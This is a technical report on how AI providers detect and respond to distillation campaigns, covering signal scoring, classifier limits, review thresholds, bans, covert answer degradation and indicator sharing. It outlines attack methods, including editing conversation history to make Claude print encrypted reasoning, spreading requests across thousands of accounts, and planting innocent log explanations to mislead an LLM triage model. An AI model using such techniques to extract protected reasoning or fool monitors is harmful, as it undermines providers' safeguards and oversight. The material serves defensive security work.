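In the example, the starting odds that an account belongs to a campaign are 1 to 1,999, or −3.3 points. The third signal below is that an account tends to start requests just after another account's answers end.

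| Signal | Campaign accounts | Harmless accounts | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared template | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 3.0 |
| Taking turns | 80% | 1% | 80 | 1.9 |
| Starting after another's answer | 80% | 8% | 10 | 1.0 |

An account with all three signals scores −3.3 + 3.0 + 1.9 + 1.0 = 2.6. The unrounded score corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1, or a 99.7 per cent chance, that the account belongs to a campaign.

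This figure is far too high because it counts overlapping evidence more than once. As before, 20 per cent of the harmless accounts that share a template also take turns, so among accounts with the first signal, the second has a ratio of 80/20, or 4. The third signal is another measure of the same timing habit. If every account that takes turns also shows it, its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. The corrected odds are then (1/1,999) × 900 × 4 × 1, or about 1.8 to 1. That is a 64 per cent chance, which justifies a closer look but is far from certain.

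A reviewer can read the score line by line, which makes such mistakes easier to find. The operator needs to know how common each signal is among harmless accounts and among campaign accounts. The harmless share comes from ordinary traffic. The campaign share comes from past or simulated campaigns, so it is usually a rough guess, but errors in it usually matter less than errors in the harmless share. If only 40 per cent of campaign accounts took turns, the signal would lose 0.3 points, whereas a tenfold error in a small harmless share would change the score by a whole point.

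### Correcting for overlap

Measuring each ratio among accounts that already show the other signals is the most accurate correction, but there are soon too few such accounts to measure. *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer models for combining multiple sources of evidence* (2021) combines rules and models for detecting fraudulent transactions, and assumes independence because the exact calculation is intractable.

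A rougher correction shrinks the total. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors, in which k sources with correlation ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three signals with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. The operator could instead count only the strongest signal from each source, but this can discard real evidence. In a model that Shao and colleagues built, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports at a dependence of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. They were worth exactly one only when they were copies.

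The weight given to repeated evidence needs a limit too, or a noisy rule that fires 50 times will outweigh everything else. Microsoft Defender, a security product, ranks incidents with a score that levels off as evidence repeats. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) gives the settings. In an incident of average size, a piece of evidence counts as 1 if it occurs once, 1.5 if it occurs twice and 2.5 if it occurs ten times, and the value always stays below 3. The score also gives more weight to rare evidence and limits how much a single alert can contribute.

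Freitas and colleagues asked experts to pick the incidents that most needed attention at 1,000 organisations. Of the incidents in the system's top ten, 92.8 per cent were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1 per cent when incidents were ranked by severity and 46.7 per cent when ranked by number of alerts. Without weights that security researchers had adjusted by hand, the system's figure fell to 79.3 per cent, so human judgement about which evidence matters contributed a lot. The experts ranked incidents by urgency, so these figures don't measure how well the system identifies real attacks.

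Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested added scores against labelled attacks in eight datasets. The scores used only basic details such as an alert's time, type and severity. On average, they ranked a true alert above a false one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for severity alone. In the two datasets where true alerts were rarest, reviewing only the top-ranked tenth of alerts would have missed one of 44 true alerts in one dataset and one of 51 in the other. The most useful measure was how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour. Rarity alone was no better than chance, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

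These scores used events from before and after each alert, so an operator would have to wait about half an hour for them. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier events, the average fell from 92 to 75 per cent, barely better than severity. The thief who exported Cloudflare's support cases needed less than four minutes, so scores like these suit extraction campaigns better than fast data theft.

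### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each signal and each combination of signals. It can also learn that two timing signals overlap. But it needs examples from many different campaigns, because 5,000 accounts from three campaigns are closer to three independent examples than to 5,000.

With so few examples, a classifier may learn an incidental feature of its training data. Canale trained one on program files to recognise malicious software. It flagged 0.09 per cent of harmless files built with tools found in its training data, but 29.9 per cent of those built with other tools. A classifier for model extraction could make the same mistake if, for instance, every campaign in its training data had used payment cards from one issuer.

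The labels also contain errors. *SIR-Bench* (2026) cites operational data in which experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85 to 90 per cent of true alerts and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false ones. A classifier trained on their decisions will tend to repeat their mistakes. Its results are also harder to check, because software can estimate which signals influenced a result but seldom gives an exact account like the sum above.

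Mixed designs avoid some of these problems. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) combined automatic anomaly detection on several data streams with expert-assigned scores. It reports that this design found abuse about ten times more effectively and far outperformed rules, and that explanations helped investigators improve the design.

Some operators now use a language model to assess the combined evidence. In Canale's tests, a model removed 90 per cent of the false alerts it received but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when attackers had planted innocent explanations in the logs. Canale then sent the highest-scoring alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was very high. The complete system found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day, and the model dismissed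 none of the 25 attacks it received. In three further simulations, it dismissed four attacks.

*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) restricts the model further, to labelling each kind of evidence as benign, inconclusive or suspicious. Logical rules then combine the labels, so reviewers can see which label was wrong. On hard cases, the model still mistook harmless changes in behaviour for hijacked accounts.

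Most operators do best with rules where a single match justifies blocking a transfer, and with scores summed across signals for detecting campaigns. A classifier's output can be one of those signals.

### What one alert should cover

An alert can concern a single request or everything that an organisation does.

| Unit | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A transfer or link that the operator can still stop | Gives the reviewer little context |
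| Account | A stolen key or integration token | Misses work spread over many accounts |
| Cluster | A campaign that uses many accounts | A wrong link brings in innocent customers |
| Organisation | Contract breaches and repeated campaigns | Mixes unrelated teams and depends on correct attribution |

Grouping signals into larger units brings scattered evidence together. In Canale's simulation, spreading each signal's score to linked people, devices and services raised the detection rate for attacks that crossed several systems from 62 to 81 per cent, with the same signals and the same limit of ten false alerts a day.

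The unit also changes the precision. Of the 5,600 accounts with both signals in the earlier example, 3,600 belong to campaigns. Suppose there are ten campaigns, and the 2,000 harmless accounts belong to 400 small companies with five accounts each. Precision is 64 per cent if the operator counts accounts, but 2.4 per cent (10 in 410) if it counts clusters. A published precision therefore means little unless the unit is clear.

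### A threshold that reviewers can manage

The right threshold depends on how many cases people can review. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert and that hundreds a day remain after filtering. Four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts can handle 96 cases a day at 15 minutes each, so reviewing the 5,600 accounts would take them about 58 working days.

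If the operator groups the accounts and each cluster takes an hour to review, the 410 clusters take 17 days. Ranking the clusters makes this delay less harmful. The campaigns average 360 flagged accounts each, compared with five for the companies, so reviewers who start with the largest clusters would probably reach all ten campaigns on the first day. Size shouldn't be the only criterion, because a small campaign could then wait for weeks behind large schools and companies.

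To set the threshold, the operator can score data from several past weeks and find the level that only a manageable number of clusters exceeded. It has to repeat this as the service grows. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks found within the same daily limit halved. Suspected weight theft also needs a reserved place in the review queue, because a rush of extraction alerts could otherwise delay its review.

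*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a system that dismissed every alert would create no work for reviewers but miss every attack. The share of alerts that reach reviewers is therefore useful only alongside the share of attacks the system dismisses.

### Evidence that builds up over weeks

A patient attacker may never produce enough evidence in a single day or week, but checking repeatedly also produces more false alarms. Suppose a signal appears in 50 per cent of weeks for an attack campaign and 10 per cent of weeks for a harmless account. If the operator raised an alert the first time the signal appeared, 81 per cent of harmless accounts would trigger one within 16 weeks.

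A running score like the one for hidden leaks of weights avoids this. The operator multiplies the score by 0.5/0.1, or 5, in each week with the signal and by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, in each week without it. A harmless account's score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, so it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A campaign's score takes about nine weeks on average to reach 100.

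The guarantee applies to each account separately, so a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm could still mean 100,000 false alarms among 10 million accounts. To expect no more than ten, the operator has to set the threshold at a million, which a campaign takes about 27 weeks to reach. If the operator watches only the 410 clusters, a threshold of 1,000 gives fewer than one false alarm on average, and a campaign reaches it in about 14 weeks. Each cluster's score has to start with fresh data, because the evidence that singled out the cluster would otherwise count twice.

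Double counting can also happen from week to week. A company that runs the same benchmark every Monday shows the signal every week, and its score passes 100 after three weeks. The multipliers have to reflect how often the signal recurs in harmless accounts that have already shown it.

Many security products let old evidence fade instead. In Canale's system, a new signal of weight w changes an account's risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and the risk halves every six hours. Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession give a risk of 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. One such signal a day never takes the risk above about 0.52, so a slow campaign could continue indefinitely without raising an alert. An operator would benefit from running a score that fades quickly to detect theft and another that fades more slowly to detect extraction.

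### Testing before relying on the alerts

The easiest test is to replay a past campaign. The operator runs the old logs through the current system, preserving the original arrival times so that any delays are reproduced. Detecting the campaign is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch unknown campaigns, since the operator knows about this one only because something exposed it.

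Injecting simulated campaigns into ordinary traffic covers more cases. The simulated accounts should be as rare as real ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision misleads when a test contains too many attacks. If half the accounts in a test belonged to campaigns, the template detector's precision would be 99.9 per cent instead of 31. Testers should also withhold some types of attack from the people who tune the system. Canale's complete system found about 60 per cent of attacks in the main tests but 17 per cent of those whose types were not used in tuning.

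The operator should freeze the thresholds and then test them on later weeks, to see whether they still work when traffic changes. On the real chat logs described earlier, they only partly did. The operator should also treat each week, rather than each test, as one independent observation, because accounts in the same week are affected by the same news and deadlines. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives an example in which 960 test windows produced no false alarms. If the windows had been independent, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.3 per cent. But they came from only 24 weeks, so the data ruled out only rates above about 12 per cent.

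Removing one log source at a time shows what each contributes and how an outage would affect detection. In the running example, losing the request times would leave only the template signal. Reviewers would have to check 14,500 accounts instead of 5,600, although 900 more of them would belong to campaigns. The test should remove the whole source, because either timing signal could partly replace the other.

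Microsoft has tested an AI agent that searches for activity existing alerts have missed. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, Freitas and Gharib (2026) hid every alert from one phase of an attack and left the other records in place. The agent recovered about two thirds of the hidden activity, and 97 per cent of what it reported was correct. The test covered only ten incidents, all of them complex.

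### Little evidence from AI services

The best field evidence comes from general security work. In normal use, customers graded 1,088 of the Microsoft agent's alerts and confirmed 80.1 per cent. This measures precision only for the alerts customers chose to grade, and it gives no detection rate. Most other studies rely on test networks or simulations. Only one of the eight datasets that Uetz and colleagues used contains ordinary activity from a real company. When Canale tried the simulated company's methods on a real log of sign-ins, the methods found the planted attackers within the daily limit only once.

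None of these studies measured model extraction. Canale simulated weight theft, but with complete logs and intact identifiers. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* compares timing with content, but takes its content results from the earlier tests on chat logs, and it notes that providers do not publish how their own tools for finding coordinated accounts work. Each provider therefore has to measure on its own traffic how much template and timing signals overlap among harmless customers. In the example, this overlap lowered precision from 97 to 64 per cent.

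## Responding to alerts and measuring the result

An account with a 64 per cent chance of belonging to a campaign, like those in the running example, needs a closer look, but banning it would be premature. The operator can choose a response by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If acting wrongly costs C and acting correctly prevents a loss of B, the response is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above

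C / (C + B)

If banning an honest customer does nine times as much harm as banning a campaign account prevents, the operator should be at least 90 per cent sure before banning anyone. But if the theft of weight files would do 10,000 times as much harm as a delayed upload, a 0.01 per cent chance of theft justifies blocking the upload.

### From watching to cutting off traffic

| Response | Evidence it needs | What a mistake costs |
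|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | One weak signal | A reviewer's time and some of the customer's privacy |
| Limit its requests | Two signals with no obvious harmless cause | Slow service and unfinished batch jobs |
| Require an identity check | Several signals, or a link to a known campaign | Some honest customers leave |
| Block requests | A match between the request itself and a known attack | A missing answer, which may break an application |
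| Ban the account | Strong evidence from separate sources, and human review | The customer loses the service and anything built on it |
| Act on a whole cluster | Strong evidence about the group and about each account's place in it | One wrong link cuts off many customers |
| Revoke keys | Use that the owner can't explain, or a key that has become public | Every program that uses the key stops |
| Cut egress | An unexplained read and a transfer to a new destination | Uploads stop, and a broad cut stops the service too |

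The last two responses are severe, but the operator often has to use them first, because a thief with a stolen token may need only a few minutes. An extraction campaign usually lasts long enough for the operator to start with milder ones.

An identity check suits uncertain alerts because its result provides new evidence. In the running example, 5,600 accounts show both signals, and 3,600 of them belong to campaigns. Suppose 90 per cent of the honest customers pass the check, while 20 per cent of the campaign accounts pass using borrowed or stolen documents. Then 2,880 campaign accounts and 200 honest ones fail, so a failed check raises the probability that an account belongs to a campaign from 64 to about 94 per cent. The 200 honest customers need a way to appeal, and the 720 campaign accounts that passed still need monitoring.

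Revoking a stolen key may not lock out the thief. In the earlier case, somebody signed in to d.reyes's account and created key K7. A thief with the engineer's password can create another key within a minute. The insurer would also have to reset the password, end open sessions and look for other keys created from the account since the suspicious sign-in.

Mistaken bans have already driven some customers away. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI closed the accounts of some people who used its coding agent, Codex, to reverse-engineer software, including one who had been studying Samsung televisions. The first reports date from 12 October, and on 26 October an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. Some researchers who check what their devices send to manufacturers are moving to models they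 can run on their own machines, where the provider has no telemetry.

### Bans that only move the traffic

Banning campaign accounts one at a time may not reduce what the attacker collects, because most large campaigns have far more accounts than they need. If the attacker wants D answers a day and has N working accounts that can each send at most L requests a day, the attacker collects the smaller of D and N × L each day.

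Moonshot's alleged relay, for example, sent about 30,000 requests a day through 5,380 accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, 300 accounts could have carried all of them, so the provider would have had to ban more than 94 per cent of the accounts to reduce the relay's traffic.

The attacker can also buy new accounts, use another company's service or, as Alibaba allegedly did, move to a second pool of accounts. Gradual bans also let the attacker compare the banned accounts with those still active and work out what gave the banned ones away.

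It is usually better to extend the cluster first, using payment, prompt and timing records, and then act on all its accounts at once. The provider can also put low limits on new accounts that resemble the banned ones.

Very fast bans can work even when the provider finds accounts one by one. Suppose an account costs the attacker $5 and sends 36 requests an hour, about the average for Alibaba's accounts at their peak. If the account lasts 30 days, the attacker collects almost 26,000 answers at about 0.02 cents each, not counting the price of using the model. If the provider bans it after two hours, the attacker collects 72 answers at about 7 cents each. The attacker can send requests faster to compensate, but this makes each account easier to notice.

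### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic now combines fast bans with measures that make its models' reasoning harder to extract from any account. The defences include limits on reusing reasoning traces, a two-stage classifier, bans that often come within two hours, and charges for blocked requests. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026) reports early evidence that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data.

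The limits on reasoning prevent one way of extracting Claude's reasoning. When a program calls Claude through the API, it receives the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" that it can't read. It sends the block back with the rest of the conversation at the next turn, so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the part of the conversation that came before the block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

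The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the affected blocks. The check covers every account on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of distillation abuse among new accounts.

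On some models, including those two, only the account that produced a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for distillers to continue their saved conversations on new accounts after a ban. The developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that the API can ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing, so a ban can make material the attacker has already collected less useful.

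Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the two-stage design, which the company built to stop harmful answers. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one examines only those the first flags. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it sends exchanges for further checking rather than refusing them.

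Suppose the first stage flags 2 per cent of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 4 per cent of those. The combined false-positive rate is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08 per cent, and the expensive classifier runs on about a fiftieth of the traffic. If the first stage catches 98 per cent of extraction attempts and the second confirms 95 per cent of those, together they catch about 93 per cent, and the second stage cannot recover any attempts the first missed.

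Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to search for a way past the safeguards. If each attempt costs five cents and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker pays $50 per success instead of five cents. However, honest developers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

Honest developers also have to adapt to the limits on reasoning. Many programs summarise the early turns of a long conversation, add reminders or change tools partway through, and any of these changes can make the conversation fail the new check. Letting the API drop the reasoning blocks keeps the program running but can significantly increase output tokens, which the developer pays for. A developer who removes a password from a conversation's history also has to remove all the reasoning after it. Anthropic offers replacement features for the most common cases, and users of its own applications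 don't need to change anything.

The defences may also cost the provider revenue, because distillers are sometimes paying customers. The US agencies describe distillers buying premium subscriptions in bulk.

### What the reported figures count

The reduction of 90 to 99 per cent is in the data that distillers obtained. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle, quotes a more specific claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. A distiller who trains a copy on ordinary answers, without the reasoning, could keep collecting those answers without affecting that number.

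A provider can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method that Anthropic hasn't noticed, the real reduction would be smaller than the reported one. Distillers who moved to another company's model would lower the figure for Claude but not the total amount of extraction.

A 90 per cent reduction would also leave ten times as many exchanges as a 99 per cent reduction. Of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, a 90 per cent reduction would leave about 15 million, close to the total for all three laboratories in the February announcement, while a 99 per cent reduction would leave about 1.5 million.

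Anthropic also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent and bans on tens of thousands of accounts, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. If the rate is a share of harmless accounts, it allows the 10,000 or so false alarms in the running example. If it is a share of banned accounts, 50,000 bans would include fewer than 50 innocent customers. Estimating how many honest customers lost their accounts requires knowing which share the rate measures. The company also describes the system as roughly as robust as its safeguards against biological weapons, but this compares two of its own systems and doesn't give a detection rate.

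OpenAI measured its defences by attacking its own models. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that test attacks extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that follows an edited message, and classifiers check the parameters of tool calls for hidden reasoning.

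If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 500 million attempts to collect a million traces, compared with 1.9 million before. But the attempts may not be independent. The figure could also mean that one technique in 500 works every time, and an attacker who found it could keep using it. The unnamed laboratory that tried more than twelve thousand requests on Claude was searching for such techniques. OpenAI's figure is therefore good evidence that known attacks now fail, but weaker evidence of how much a determined distiller could collect.

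O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and may need to read them to notice that an automated agent is going wrong. With less visible reasoning, a faulty agent could run longer before anyone stops it.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

An attacker who is blocked or banned learns that the provider has noticed them. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts to make the answers less useful as training data. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice applies to "high-confidence" malicious requests and that providers should not tell the user about the change.

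The argument for secrecy is that notifying distillers helps them avoid the defence. Without notice, software that switches routes after every block would have nothing to trigger a switch, and the attacker might spend weeks paying for data that makes its model worse. This advantage may not last, because the accused companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, according to the same advisory.

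The main argument against it is that a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. If the law firm in the earlier example were suspected because of its 60,000 repetitive requests, its contract tool might start missing clauses, and the firm would probably blame the model or its own software. The provider would also lose its best source of information about mistakes, because customers can't appeal a penalty they don't know about. OpenAI, for example, learned from complaints that it was blocking legitimate users of Codex.

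Altered answers are a particular risk to research because they could spoil experiments without the researchers noticing. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that outside researchers, including academics, commonly distil commercial models as part of their work. Model evaluators face the same risk, since the hollowed-matrix monitor described earlier flagged every harmless maths benchmark run from ten accounts. A provider that altered those answers would falsify published measurements of its own model.

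How serious this is depends on the threshold. The advisory's summary uses "suspected" where Hsiao uses "high-confidence". In the running example, altering answers for every account with both signals would affect 2,000 honest accounts along with the 3,600 from campaigns. Requiring a human decision for each cluster, logging every altered answer and excluding registered researchers would reduce the harm, but the customer would still depend entirely on the provider to find the mistake. An open restriction is safer in most cases, and Anthropic's limits on reasoning show that one is possible. The API's response lists the blocks it dropped, so an honest developer can see what happened.

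### Sampling that makes answers harder to learn from

Antidistillation sampling is a more systematic way to alter answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. The sampler favours those that are likely to mislead a student model, meaning a model that trains on the answers. In simplified form, each token's score is

score = log p + λh

where p is the probability the model gave the token, h is an estimate of how much the token would harm the student's training, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and λh is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × e, or about 1.09, so the model now picks it about 64 per cent of the time. If λ is too high, the answers become worse for readers as well.

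*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning traces and also considers how easily a distiller could detect the changes. Detection matters because a distiller that spots altered traces can discard them and train on the rest.

Altering answers is harder to use against campaigns with many accounts. The plain-matrix monitor identified only 12 to 31 per cent of a campaign's accounts, so altering the answers to those accounts alone would leave at least 69 per cent of the training data untouched if each account collected the same amount. Altering everyone's answers slightly would cover the whole campaign without having to identify its accounts, but it would make the service worse for every honest customer. A compromise is to alter the reasoning traces but not the final answers. This does less damage to customers who use only the answers, but more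 to those who use the traces to check an agent's work.

### Sharing indicators between companies

Correlating activity across companies, as the agencies advise, depends on sharing indicators, which are details that help another company recognise the same attacker. Some indicators are much easier to share than others.

| Indicator | Use to another company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt or template | Finds the same client software | It may contain a customer's text |
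| Addresses of a proxy network | Finds related sign-ins | Home addresses change hands quickly |
| Disposable email domains | Finds accounts from the same supplier | Honest users have them too |
| Payment details | Finds a common payer | Tokens often differ between companies, and card data is sensitive |
| Request timing | Finds the same dispatcher | Companies with honest shared queues match as well |
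| Description of an attack technique | Lets others fix the weakness | It would help attackers if it leaked |

Companies can compare some details without exchanging them in readable form. For example, two providers could agree on a secret key, use it to hash suspicious email addresses, and compare the hashes to find the addresses they have in common. Anyone with the key could still hash a guessed address and look for a match, so the method needs a trusted partner or a more elaborate protocol.

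Privacy law and customer contracts may restrict what a provider can share, especially the text of prompts. Competitors who jointly decide whom to refuse could raise concerns under competition law, and a company that wrongly accuses a customer of theft could face a legal claim. Commercial interests can also discourage sharing. For example, Google sells access to Claude through its cloud and competes with it through Gemini, so Anthropic has reason to be careful about describing Claude's weaknesses.

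Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one provider shared all 5,600 accounts from the running example and others banned every match, honest customers behind the 2,000 harmless accounts could lose access to several services because of one company's error. A shared indicator should therefore prompt a review rather than a ban. The recipient also needs to know where the indicator came from. Otherwise, if company A flags an account on a tip from B, B could count A's flag as independent confirmation, and the evidence would look twice as strong as it is.

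In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had shared intelligence about the cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The advisory also shares information, and according to The Next Web it lists which models each company targeted and how the requests were disguised. Neither is a standing system in which providers, clouds and aggregators exchange indicators as they find them, and SecureWorld saw no established channel between competing laboratories.

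The main reason to warn other companies privately is speed, since a private warning could reach them months before a public report does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated exchanges with its models to extract hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption protecting it. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, and OpenAI published the report on 30 September. Anthropic was dealing with a similar technique around the same time.

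Some protections work across clouds without any exchange of customer records. Anthropic's limits on reasoning also apply to certain models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, so a distiller can't avoid them just by switching clouds.

### Measuring the harm prevented

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success because it rises when detection improves, but also when attackers open more accounts or the provider bans more honest customers. Better measures are how much the attacker obtained and how much the response harmed other people.

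| Area | Measure |
|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Unauthorised charges, and time from first misuse to revocation |
| Extraction | Useful answers collected before the campaign ended, and the attacker's cost for each |
| Weight theft | Share of the weights that left before the block |
| Data theft | Distinct records taken, and working passwords or keys among them |
| Honest customers | Wrong blocks and bans, and the time until service returned |

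The harm from extraction isn't proportional to the number of answers collected. In Khilar's experiment, a small model gained 8.8 percentage points from 1,640 answers and only 10.4 from 3,000. Cutting the larger campaign by almost half would have prevented less than a sixth of the gain. A provider can estimate the gain from a real campaign by training a small model on the answers it collected. In a related test, OpenAI compared student models trained on exact reasoning traces with those trained on summaries. O'Shei reports that the exact traces produced better students on coding and defensive security work, which supports protecting the exact traces first.

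Timing also matters. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could still try to limit what went into that model. If Anthropic had detected the campaign a month after the release, it might have issued just as many bans but prevented much less.

The provider also has to check whether the traffic came back, using the search for replacement accounts described earlier. If a campaign sent 100,000 requests a day and 90,000 a day reappear on new accounts, the provider has reduced the campaign's traffic by 10 per cent, however many accounts it closed.

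Two separate detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many campaigns went undetected. Suppose checking payment records finds 40 campaigns, checking prompts finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Checking prompts therefore found half of the campaigns in the payment list. If it also found half of all campaigns, there are about 60 in total (40 × 30 / 20). The two methods together found 50, so about ten remain undetected. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same campaigns, as they might with a careful relay.

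The provider can test whether a new defence caused an improvement by applying it to a random half of the suspected clusters and comparing how much data attackers obtain through each half. It should assign whole clusters. If it splits a cluster, the attacker could move work from the restricted accounts to the unrestricted ones and make the defence look better than it is. Attackers would keep taking data through the undefended half during the test, so random assignment is easier to justify for comparing two defences than for comparing one defence with none.
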